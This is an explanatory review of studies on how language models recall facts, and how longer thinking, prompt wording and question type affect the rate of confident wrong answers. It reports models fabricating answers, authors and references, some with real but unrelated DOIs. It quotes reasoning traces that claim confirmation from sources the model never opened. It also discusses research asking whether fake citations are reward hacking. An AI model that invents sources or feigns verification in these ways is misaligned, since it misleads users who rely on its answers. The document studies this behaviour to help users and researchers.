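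To measure this effect, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. They used only first tokens that the model had given a low probability, and pairs in which it had given the right and wrong tokens similar probabilities. If the hint merely narrowed the options, a model should continue from "L" to "London" as confidently as from "P" to "Paris", whichever was correct. The four models tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models had evidently stored something about many of these answers, but the margin is modest and doesn't show how much of the 95% encoding rate in WikiProfile is real storage.

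Wrong hints changed the model's answer on 63% to 89% of the questions, about as often as correct hints did. The new answer was almost always wrong but usually of the right type. Sok and colleagues placed the hint inside the model's reply, which most chatbot users can't do, but a half-remembered name in a question might well have a similar effect. The models also couldn't find the right start to an answer by themselves. When the researchers had a Llama model try 36 possible first characters, the results included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the model usually selected its own wrong answer instead.

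WikiProfile's scoring also makes the gap between encoding and recall look wider than many users would find it. A fact counts as encoded if the model answers one out of two questions correctly, but as known only if it answers four out of four. By this standard, GPT-5 directly knows about 65% of its encoded facts, but it answers both forward questions, which follow the direction of the original text, for 82.9% of them. About half of the gap therefore disappears for users who ask only in that direction.

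Abstentions don't count in the grade, so a model that gives one correct answer and answers "I don't know" seven times gets the same perfect score as a model that is correct eight times. This hardly affects the totals, because abstentions and partly correct answers together made up less than 5% of responses, and other ways of counting them gave nearly the same results. A fact counts as unknown only if at least half of the graded responses to some question about it are wrong, and the models had no room to hedge because the prompt instructed them to respond only with the answer. They therefore fabricated answers, without any sign of doubt, to questions about facts that, according to the encoding test, they had stored. A user can't tell such an answer from one about a fact that the model never learned.

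### From rare facts to minority views

The facts in WikiProfile are also rare only by Wikipedia's standards, and even the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia's pages belongs to one of the most heavily used sources of training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) concludes that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many training documents state that fact and attach it to the right name. Only the largest models show knowledge of the paper's hardest facts. A death date printed in one local obituary could easily be missing from a model that encodes 98% of WikiProfile.

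WikiProfile also does not test whether a model has stored more than one account of the same thing, because the researchers discarded every question with several possible answers. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used only such questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text, looking for pairs that disagree about a detail. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26, 1910, and another gives it as August 27. They kept 1,094 questions for which independent sources supported both accounts, and had 32 models answer them without access to any sources.

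The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts of these obscure matters without error for 52.4% of the questions. It gave only one account, also without error, for 45.3%, and gave neither or included something wrong for 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did about as well.

Models gave both accounts of a subject more often when more text supported the less common one. Pan and colleagues counted the pages supporting each account in their collection, which stands in for the models' actual training text. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common account went with a 15-point rise in the share of answers that gave both. The same increase for the more common account went with a 14-point rise in the share that gave only one. More text about a subject therefore doesn't by itself bring out the minority account, and may even make a model less likely to mention it.

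This experiment has no encoding test, so it can't show whether a model had stored the account it left out. At least one of the 32 models gave both accounts for 81% of the questions, and none did for the other 206. The less common account is also often a copied error, such as a birthday that is off by a day, rather than a view that anyone defends.

The evidence from facts applies fairly well to positions that scholars have published under their own names. "Graham Twigg blamed anthrax for the Black Death" is a fact with a subject and an object, and if Wikipedia mentions it, a frontier model has probably stored it. But the student's request is harder than any question in WikiProfile, because the student mentions neither Twigg nor anthrax, asks for every such position at once, and supplies none of the surrounding text. The student could ask for a long history of research on the Black Death, hoping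 that writing it would help the model recall Twigg, as a real article would. However, the passages in WikiProfile were genuine, whereas the model's own history could also include fabrications such as the "Padua school".

A model may, however, never have learned which opinions are common among groups such as nurses or Black Republicans, in which case no wording of the prompt can recover them. People seldom mention their groups when they write online, so few documents connect a view to the group that holds it.

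## Letting the model reason for longer before it answers

Letting a model think is one of the few ways to get a stored fact out of it without already knowing part of the answer. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not directly recall. Many chatbots let the user turn thinking on or choose how long it lasts, so a student whose first reply mentioned only the anthrax theory might reasonably pick the longest setting and ask again. Two research findings about thinking seem to conflict but can both be true, because the groups behind them counted different things. One group found that thinking brings out correct answers that a model would otherwise almost never give, and the other found that longer thinking often adds wrong answers and few correct ones.

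### Correct answers that need thinking

Reasoning for longer helps a model with a math problem because the model can solve it in steps. Recalling who wrote a certain book involves no such steps, so longer reasoning would not be expected to help.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested such questions on three models that can answer with or without thinking: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from fixed templates. They collected up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

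Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap between pass@k with and without thinking often widened as k grew. For Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k. A wide gap at high k means that thinking makes some very rare correct answers more likely. Suppose a model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts without thinking and once in 50 with it. On a single attempt, thinking raises the chance of a correct answer by only about 2 percentage points, but over 100 attempts it raises the chance of at least one correct answer from about 10% to 87%.

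The gains don't seem to come from breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and thinking helped no more with the questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps than with the others, though there were too few of those for a strong comparison. The least accurate model gained the most, which suggests that weaker models have more trouble recalling what they have stored.

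### What the extra text does

A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can do more if it writes more text before answering, even if that text is meaningless. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated up to the length of the original, and then had the model answer the question. These are the percentages of single attempts that were correct.

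| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The length of the filler matters in itself. The researchers wrote "Let me think." only once to check whether the model simply works better in its thinking mode, whatever the text contains. This helped less than the long version.

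In one case, the question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking, although its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. It also answered 2018 when given long filler, but not when given a single "Let me think."

On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as the filler grew to about 2,048 tokens, then steadily declined. Filler accounts for most of the single-attempt gain in the table, but no length of filler matched real thinking across many attempts. So the content of the thinking must matter too, particularly for answers that the model rarely gives.

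### Related facts, true and false

In its thinking, the model listed possible answers, proposed searches, or recalled facts related to the question. It rarely worked through a chain of logic. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts helped by making the answer easier to recall, much as hearing "doctor" makes people quicker to recognize "nurse". They call this *factual priming*.

The researchers used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of thinking, and removed any that repeated the question or stated the answer. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the remaining facts and had it answer again. Even with thinking turned off, the model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length. In thinking mode, a short list of facts worked as well as the full thinking on EntityQuestions.

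For example, the researchers asked the model who the 10th king of Nepal was. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the 10th king and gave the model the other facts from its reasoning, with thinking turned off. It again answered Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh king.

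This example may slightly overstate the power of priming, because listing nine kings in order also counts them. No such list exists for the year of Pennington's induction. But priming could help the student. A model that first recalls that some scholars doubted the plague explanation, and that a zoologist wrote a book about it in 1984, is more likely to arrive at Graham Twigg and anthrax.

However, the model writes these facts itself, so they can be false. If it falsely writes that Italian physicians reopened the question in the 1970s, that claim may lead it to the "Padua school" in the same way.

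Gekhman and colleagues measured this risk by having Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with web search. They discarded reasoning traces that contained no facts or whose facts the search could not confirm or refute, then divided the rest into those with only true facts and those with at least one false one. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

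Part of this difference comes from the questions. An obscure question is likely to produce both false facts and a wrong answer, even if neither causes the other. The researchers therefore compared attempts that contained a false fact with attempts at the same question that contained only true facts, using questions with at least ten attempts of each kind. For each question, they plotted the accuracy of the first group against the accuracy of the second. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference, so they concluded that false facts go with wrong answers even on the same question. That is plausible, but it is hard to judge the size of the effect from the slopes, because percentages based on as few as ten attempts are noisy, and such noise flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference.

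Even when every fact in the model's thinking was true, its answer was correct less than half the time on SimpleQA-Verified, so a student who checks those facts still can't trust the answer. In a simulation, choosing only the attempts whose facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These are small gains for checking every fact with a search engine, which could have been used to look up the answer directly. The researchers see more promise in training models to favor thinking whose facts are all true.

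### When longer thinking adds wrong answers

Pass@k does not distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, counted the two separately. Test-time scaling means giving a model more computation when it answers, rather than when it is trained. They tested 14 models, without access to outside sources, on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 that resemble people's web searches, and 824 that mostly require combining several facts.

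The researchers told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those models declined more than 80% of the questions with it.

To lengthen the thinking, the researchers used the effort setting on OpenAI's and xAI's models and the limit on thinking tokens on Gemini and Claude. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, they added the word "Wait" each time the model would have stopped thinking.

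Longer thinking seldom produced more correct answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 showed the clearest improvement, with accuracy on SimpleQA rising by more than 6 percentage points as its thinking limit went from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The 256-token limit had often cut its thinking off midway, and raising the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

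Wrong answers often became more common when models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions that it had declined with less thinking, and the figure was above 85% on each of the other two sets of questions. The new errors therefore came mostly from guessing more often, rather than from forgetting facts that the model knew before.

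Two models instead gave fewer wrong answers with more thinking. The share of wrong answers fell by 2 to 8 percentage points on all three sets for xAI's Grok-3 mini, and by more than 12 points on SimpleQA for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. But these models hadn't recalled more either. Grok-3 mini declined to answer 93% of the SimpleQA questions it stopped getting wrong, and the DeepSeek model declined 89%. They answered the rest correctly. Whether wrong answers rose or fell, longer thinking mainly changed how willing a model was to answer.

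The models' thinking gives some idea of how they go from declining to guessing. When gpt-oss-20b thought briefly about when a researcher had received an honor, it declined to answer. With more thinking, it wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005, referred to the man's CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could open, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked about the size of a bond at a Florida jail in 2006, wrote "It appears I'm getting confirmation" although it had no source to confirm anything, and then gave a wrong figure.

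Zhao and colleagues describe this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also found that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its thinking at low effort, but only 17% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort thinking was more than eight times as long on average, so the model probably still wrote more before its guess than it did at low effort. The text after the guess grew the most, and in it the model kept returning to the same answer.

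In these examples, the model's reasoning expresses accurate uncertainty early on but ends in a confident fabrication. A reader who saw only the final answer would not know about the earlier uncertainty.

### Counting the extra attempts

An invented example shows how both groups of researchers could be right. Suppose a model is given the same 100 questions at low effort and then at high effort. *Accuracy* is the share of all 100 questions that it answers correctly, and *precision* is the share of the questions it doesn't decline that it answers correctly.

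| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 75% |
| High effort | 34 | 30 | 36 | 34% | 53% |

At high effort, the model attempts 24 more questions. If its other answers stay the same, 4 of the extra attempts are correct and 20 are wrong. The share of questions answered correctly rises from 30% to 34%, which is a real improvement because the model recalls four facts it didn't give before. But the number of wrong answers triples, which someone who measures only correct answers would miss.

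Whether low or high effort is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, the scores are 30 − 10L at low effort and 34 − 30L at high effort, so high effort scores better only if L is below 0.2. If L is 1, the score falls from 20 at low effort to 4 at high effort. A student who looks up every answer in a library may well prefer high effort for the four extra facts, since each error wastes only some time, but one who copies the answers into an essay should prefer low effort.

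A single combined score can hide the whole change. Zhao and colleagues also calculated an *F-score*, which balances accuracy against precision:

F = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + 2 × wrong + declined)

In the example, the F-score barely changes, from 43% at low effort to 41% at high effort. Similarly, GPT-5's actual F-score on SimpleQA stayed at around 52% while its thinking became ten times as long, although its share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points.

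The two studies also differ in that *Thinking to Recall* compared no thinking with some, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly compared some with more. When Zhao and colleagues turned thinking off, their results were much closer to those of *Thinking to Recall*. The next table gives their SimpleQA results, as percentages of all questions, without thinking (or with minimal thinking, for the GPT-5 models) and with a modest amount.

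| Model | Correct: off | Correct: on | Wrong: off | Wrong: on | Declined: off | Declined: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 55.4 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 | 2.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 39.5 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 66.7 |
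| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 47.4 | 63.5 |

For GPT-5, a little thinking doubled the number of correct answers and reduced the number of wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more but also guessed more, adding two wrong answers for each new correct one. The small Qwen models recalled nothing extra and mainly declined to answer more often, perhaps because they had never stored the answers. Thinking longer cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, which Zhao and colleagues also prove mathematically. A user can therefore expect most of the benefit from the first few hundred tokens of thinking, and less from the longest setting.

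Letting a model decline to answer often mattered more than how long it thought. When Zhao and colleagues removed the sentence that allowed the model to say "I don't know", Qwen3-8B answered more than 90% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 30% in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 48% to more than 70%. Models still guess when the sentence is included, but it is easy to add, and for these two models it prevented far more errors than any change in the length of thinking.

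Another way to use more computation is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. With 15 attempts, this reduced wrong answers for all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested, by about 5 points for o3-mini and 8 for GPT-5 mini. Accuracy barely changed except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 4 points on SimpleQA. Most of the eliminated errors became abstentions, since an unsure model may decline to answer in most of its attempts and guess in only a few.

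A rare correct answer that comes up twice in 15 attempts counts as a success under pass@k but loses a majority vote.

Longer thinking worked better when the model could look things up. On questions that require hard-to-find documents, more thinking with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the search tool, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. Turning on web search would therefore help more than choosing a higher effort setting.

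### Asking for the related facts

If related facts help a model recall an answer, a prompt could ask for them directly. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared such prompts with training a model to supply the facts. Many of the questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, need two or more facts.

The 7-billion-parameter model received a question and up to ten related facts, none of which contained the answer. It had to write in the missing connecting facts, such as the director's name. A separate, untrained model answered the question using both sets of facts, and the first model earned a reward if that answer was correct. When the trained model was given no facts to start from, 30.0% of answers on one set of questions were correct, compared with 24.2% for the same method without training.

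Asking the untrained model to write in linking facts barely improved its accuracy. With the related facts provided, it answered 27.6% of the same questions correctly, compared with 27.2% when it answered directly. Two older prompting methods worked better. Self-Ask has the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions, and RECITE has it recite relevant passages from memory before answering. These are the percentages of correct answers on four sets of questions that the researchers did not use for training.

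| Method | Average of four sets | Bamboogle (several facts) | PopQA (one fact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.6 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Self-Ask | 36.4 | 41.6 | 18.0 |
| RECITE | 38.2 | 40.8 | 19.8 |
| Full training method | 38.9 | 41.6 | 21.2 |

RECITE did nearly as well on average as the full training method, which adds a second stage that trains the model to reason. This is encouraging for ordinary users, who can write a prompt but can't retrain a model. But most of the improvement came from Bamboogle, where the model has to combine facts. Scores on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects, rose by at most about 3 points. Reciting related facts seems to help a model use what it can already recall more than it helps with obscure facts. The researchers also supplied the related facts for all of these methods, whereas a student would have to find them.

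Ying and colleagues conclude that their training brings out stored knowledge, because GPT-4o judged that more than 80% of the facts the models added could not be derived from the facts provided. An invented fact can't be derived from them either, so this percentage doesn't separate recall from fabrication. For example, GPT-4o attributed 95% of the facts added by the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to that model's own knowledge, but added facts generally improved the answers of every model except this one.

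The reward has the same weakness. It depends on the final answer and the format, so the model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether the linking fact that led to it was true or false.

### How often current models guess

The models that Zhao and colleagues tested are now at least a year old, and the newest ones are much better at both recalling facts and declining. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures both with a test called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the company scores accuracy and errors separately. Its *hallucination rate* is

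wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

This differs from Zhao and colleagues' measure, which is the share of *all* questions that a model answers wrongly. On the company's measure, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

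In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The remaining figures are calculated from these and are approximate because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
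| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

This resembles the invented example, but it compares two models instead of two settings of one model. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers about 9 more correctly than Gemini and 17 more wrongly. It scores higher overall only if a wrong answer subtracts less than about half of what a correct answer adds. Fable 5.1 may be the better choice for a student looking for leads to check, but Gemini is the better choice for one who wants to rely on the answer.

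A similar trade-off occurred between two versions of one model. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, correct and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score did not change.

Other new models improved on both measures. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. Google's models changed even more. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models at that time had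 net scores only slightly above zero. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer, so the progress is probably greater than the scores show.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows much, because a model that knows very little can achieve one by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about 1 billion parameters.

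More thinking makes little difference once these models are already thinking a lot. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next one up. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 35 to 37 at its highest setting. Among the top settings, the choice of model now matters far more than the choice of effort.

For the newest models, accuracy is better documented than the tendency to guess. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Fable 5.1 also led on accuracy, but it got about one question in five wrong.

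## Asking about obscure papers and things that do not exist

Artificial Analysis's test measures how often a model guesses, but not how the guessing changes as facts get rarer. Scholarly papers are good for measuring that because databases count each paper's citations, so researchers can tell an obscure paper from a famous one. The databases also list each paper's authors, so a program can tell a real name from an invented one.

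### Who wrote this paper?

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers in eight fields and asked who wrote them. None of the models could search the web. The researchers sorted the papers into 13 bands by citation count, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096.

The researchers used citation count as a proxy for how often a paper appears in training text. To check this, they searched a text collection used to train the open model OLMo 2 for the titles of about 6,000 papers, each together with the first author's name. Papers in the top citation band appeared 661 times on average, and those in the bottom band 0.02 times.

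The main error rate counts authors that the model left out as well as names that it invented:

error rate = (invented + omitted) / (correct + invented + omitted)

Suppose Adams, Baker and Cole wrote a paper, and a model asked who wrote it answers "Adams and Diaz". The model got one author right, invented one and missed two. Invented and missing names both count as errors, so its error rate is 75%, although only half of the names it gave are invented.

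For papers with 0–2 citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern also holds when omissions are excluded. Averaged over the three models, 98% of the names the models gave for the least cited papers were invented, compared with 24% for the most cited. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, even after the researchers controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors.

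Most papers are obscure by this standard. The researchers drew their sample from 1.9 million papers, half of which have seven citations or fewer. For papers with 5–8 citations, 97.5% of the names were invented.

The models also gave too many names. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 on average, of which 2.3 were invented. The plural "the authors" in every question may have encouraged this.

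### Recognizing authors the model could not name

Zhong and colleagues argue that the models had often stored the authors and failed to retrieve them, much like the gap between encoding and recall in WikiProfile. Their main evidence is a multiple-choice test. They showed GPT-4o each title with four lists of names, one of them correct, and adjusted its score so that pure guessing earns zero:

adjusted score = (share correct − 0.25) / 0.75

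In the first version, the three wrong lists contained random authors from the same field. In the hardest version, each wrong list kept the true first author and replaced one of the others with somebody who had worked with that person. For papers with one author, the wrong answers were three of that author's collaborators. The first column of figures below is 100% minus GPT-4o's error rate when it had to produce the names itself.

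| Citations | Named without options | Recognized among random lists | Recognized among collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 52.8% |
| 9–16 | 3.4% | 89.3% | 61.3% |
| 65–128 | 5.7% | 96.7% | 72.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 86.8% |
| Over 4,096 | 64.5% | 100.0% | 94.5% |

GPT-4o recognized far more than it could produce, but it may have picked some of the correct lists of names because no other list looked like a real team. People who write a paper together often come from the same country or specialty, and a random list of names usually doesn't look like that. Using collaborators as the wrong answers removes most of this clue, and doing so lowered the score for the least cited papers by a third.

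The harder version introduces a different clue. If the true authors are Adams, Baker and Cole, the wrong lists might be "Adams, Diaz, Cole", "Adams, Baker, Evans" and "Adams, Ford, Cole". The correct list is the only one whose names all appear in other lists, so anyone who noticed this could choose it without knowing anything about the paper. The clue is usually present when a paper has three or more authors, and absent when it has one or two. Showing the model the four lists without the title would reveal how much such clues help it, but Zhong and colleagues don't report such a test.

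Their own search of the OLMo 2 text gives another reason for doubt. If papers with 0–2 citations almost never appear there, it is hard to see how GPT-4o could have stored who wrote most of them. This isn't decisive, because GPT-4o's training text may contain more of these papers, and small differences in formatting can hide a match. Failed retrieval is a believable explanation for papers with a hundred citations, but GPT-4o probably never stored many of the authors' names for papers that almost nobody has cited.

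### A prompt with no room for "I don't know"

Changing the tone of the request made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues tried three prompts on DeepSeek-R1 with 1,004 of the papers. The average error rate was 86.4% with the original prompt, 86.2% with one that stressed care and accuracy, and 86.8% with one that told the model to act as a seasoned expert. Adding "please be very careful" to a question about an obscure paper therefore probably helps little.

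However, all three wordings demanded a list of names and nothing else, so a model that didn't know the authors had to invent some or break the required format. The researchers acknowledge that their figures may overstate how often an ordinary chatbot would invent authors. They did not test a prompt that allows the answer "unknown", which is the change of wording most likely to help. Zhao and colleagues found that one sentence permitting "I don't know" prevented many errors on factual questions.

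A model may have some basis for declining to answer. In two open models, Zhong and colleagues estimated a paper's citation count from the numbers inside the model just before it began to answer. These estimates explained about 60% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), while estimates from the wording of the title explained 13%. The models therefore contained information about how obscure a paper was, but the prompt gave them no way to use it.

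### What a request for references brings back

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for papers on a subject than to ask who wrote a paper whose title they already have. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 references, preferably from the last ten years. The subjects were major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, in which people fixate on flaws they see in their own appearance. For each disorder, they requested a general overview in one prompt and a specialized review of digital treatments in another.

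The researchers searched for all 176 references by hand in several databases, and looked through the journal issue itself before calling a reference fabricated. They found that 35 were fabricated.

| Disorder | General review | Specialized review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |
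| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 20% |

Fabrication was much rarer for depression, the most studied of the three. The effect of specialization is less clear. More than a hundred trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen have tested them for binge eating, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. A thin literature doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the specialized review of body dysmorphic disorder had the fewest trials to draw on but a smaller share of fabricated references than the general one. That specialized review was also the only review with fewer than the 20 references requested. GPT-4o may have stopped early instead of padding the list, but one reply isn't enough to show that.

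The experiment has only one reply for each prompt, so another run could have given quite different numbers. The study's significance tests also look stronger than they are, because references in the same reply aren't independent. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

A fabricated reference can pass a quick check. GPT-4o gave a DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a paper online, for 33 of the fabricated references. Of these DOIs, 21 led to a real but unrelated article, so a student who only tested whether the link worked would have accepted those references.

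Newer models do not always fabricate fewer references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected nearly 70,000 references from ten models and found fabrication rates from 11% for GPT-5 mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate for Haiku 4.5's predecessor, Haiku 3.5, was 49%. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of open models from 2025 and 2026 without web access. In every pair, the newer model gave more fabricated references per reply, mainly because it cited much more. One suggested reason is that models trained to look up references keep citing when they can't search. The fabricated share of references doubled from 10% to 20% for DeepSeek but fell from 22% to 15% for the largest Qwen model.

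Programs that check references also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The first version had extracted and classified the references badly, and the corrected figure was about 0.14%. Naser's program made a smaller error, as 8 of 75 references it marked as fabricated were real.

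Asking for sources triggers these references. When Naser asked the models about the same subjects without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the effect of the request with 900 questions on law, science and medicine and 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in base models, and the effect was 48 percentage points larger in the post-trained models. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

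Naboulsi set out to test whether training rewards models for looking well sourced, and concluded that this is possible but unproven. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply citations when asked, whether or not they have any. The models almost never abstained, even when given permission. These were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond better to that permission.

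The real references that models return are mostly to well-known papers. In Naser's audit, the median real reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study of 274,000 references from GPT-4o. Between 40% and 50% of them existed, and about 90% of those were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field. A plain request for literature therefore produces well-known papers and invented ones, but very little obscure work.

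Asking for recent work increases fabrication. All ten models that Naser tested fabricated more when the prompt requested "recent and influential" references than when it requested "seminal and foundational" ones. In *GhostCite* (2026), 28% of references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year that many models' training text barely covers.

Repeating the request helps separate real references from invented ones. Naser found that 89% of the references a model gave at least twice were real, as were 96% of those given by three or more models. But this filter also favors famous work. The references that recurred most often in GhostCite were among the best-known papers in their fields, so a student who kept only repeated references might discard the one that mentions Twigg.

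### Questions that take existence for granted

A *presupposition* is something that a question or request takes for granted. "When did the Padua school publish its findings?" presupposes that there was a Padua school, and a model that replies with a date has accepted this. "Does the Padua school exist?" does not presuppose it. A request for "the minority literature on the Black Death" correctly presupposes that such a literature exists, but the same request about the plague in one small village may presuppose something false.

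*PhantomBench* tests the effect with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". A program built them from pieces of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models treated invented items as real 16% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33% of the time when asked what they meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much newer model, the rates for invented terms were 6% and 42%.

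Presupposition isn't the only influence. A question about when a term originated also assumes the term exists, but Gemini 3.6 Flash invented an answer only 14% of the time. The researchers suggest that open questions leave more room for plausible answers than questions about a date do. A request for a whole literature is very open.

Invented items resembled rare real ones in how often models declined to answer. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, the rate of declining for invented items correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real items and at 0.31 with the rate for common ones. When the researchers checked 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer, 17% still contained a false claim about something related.

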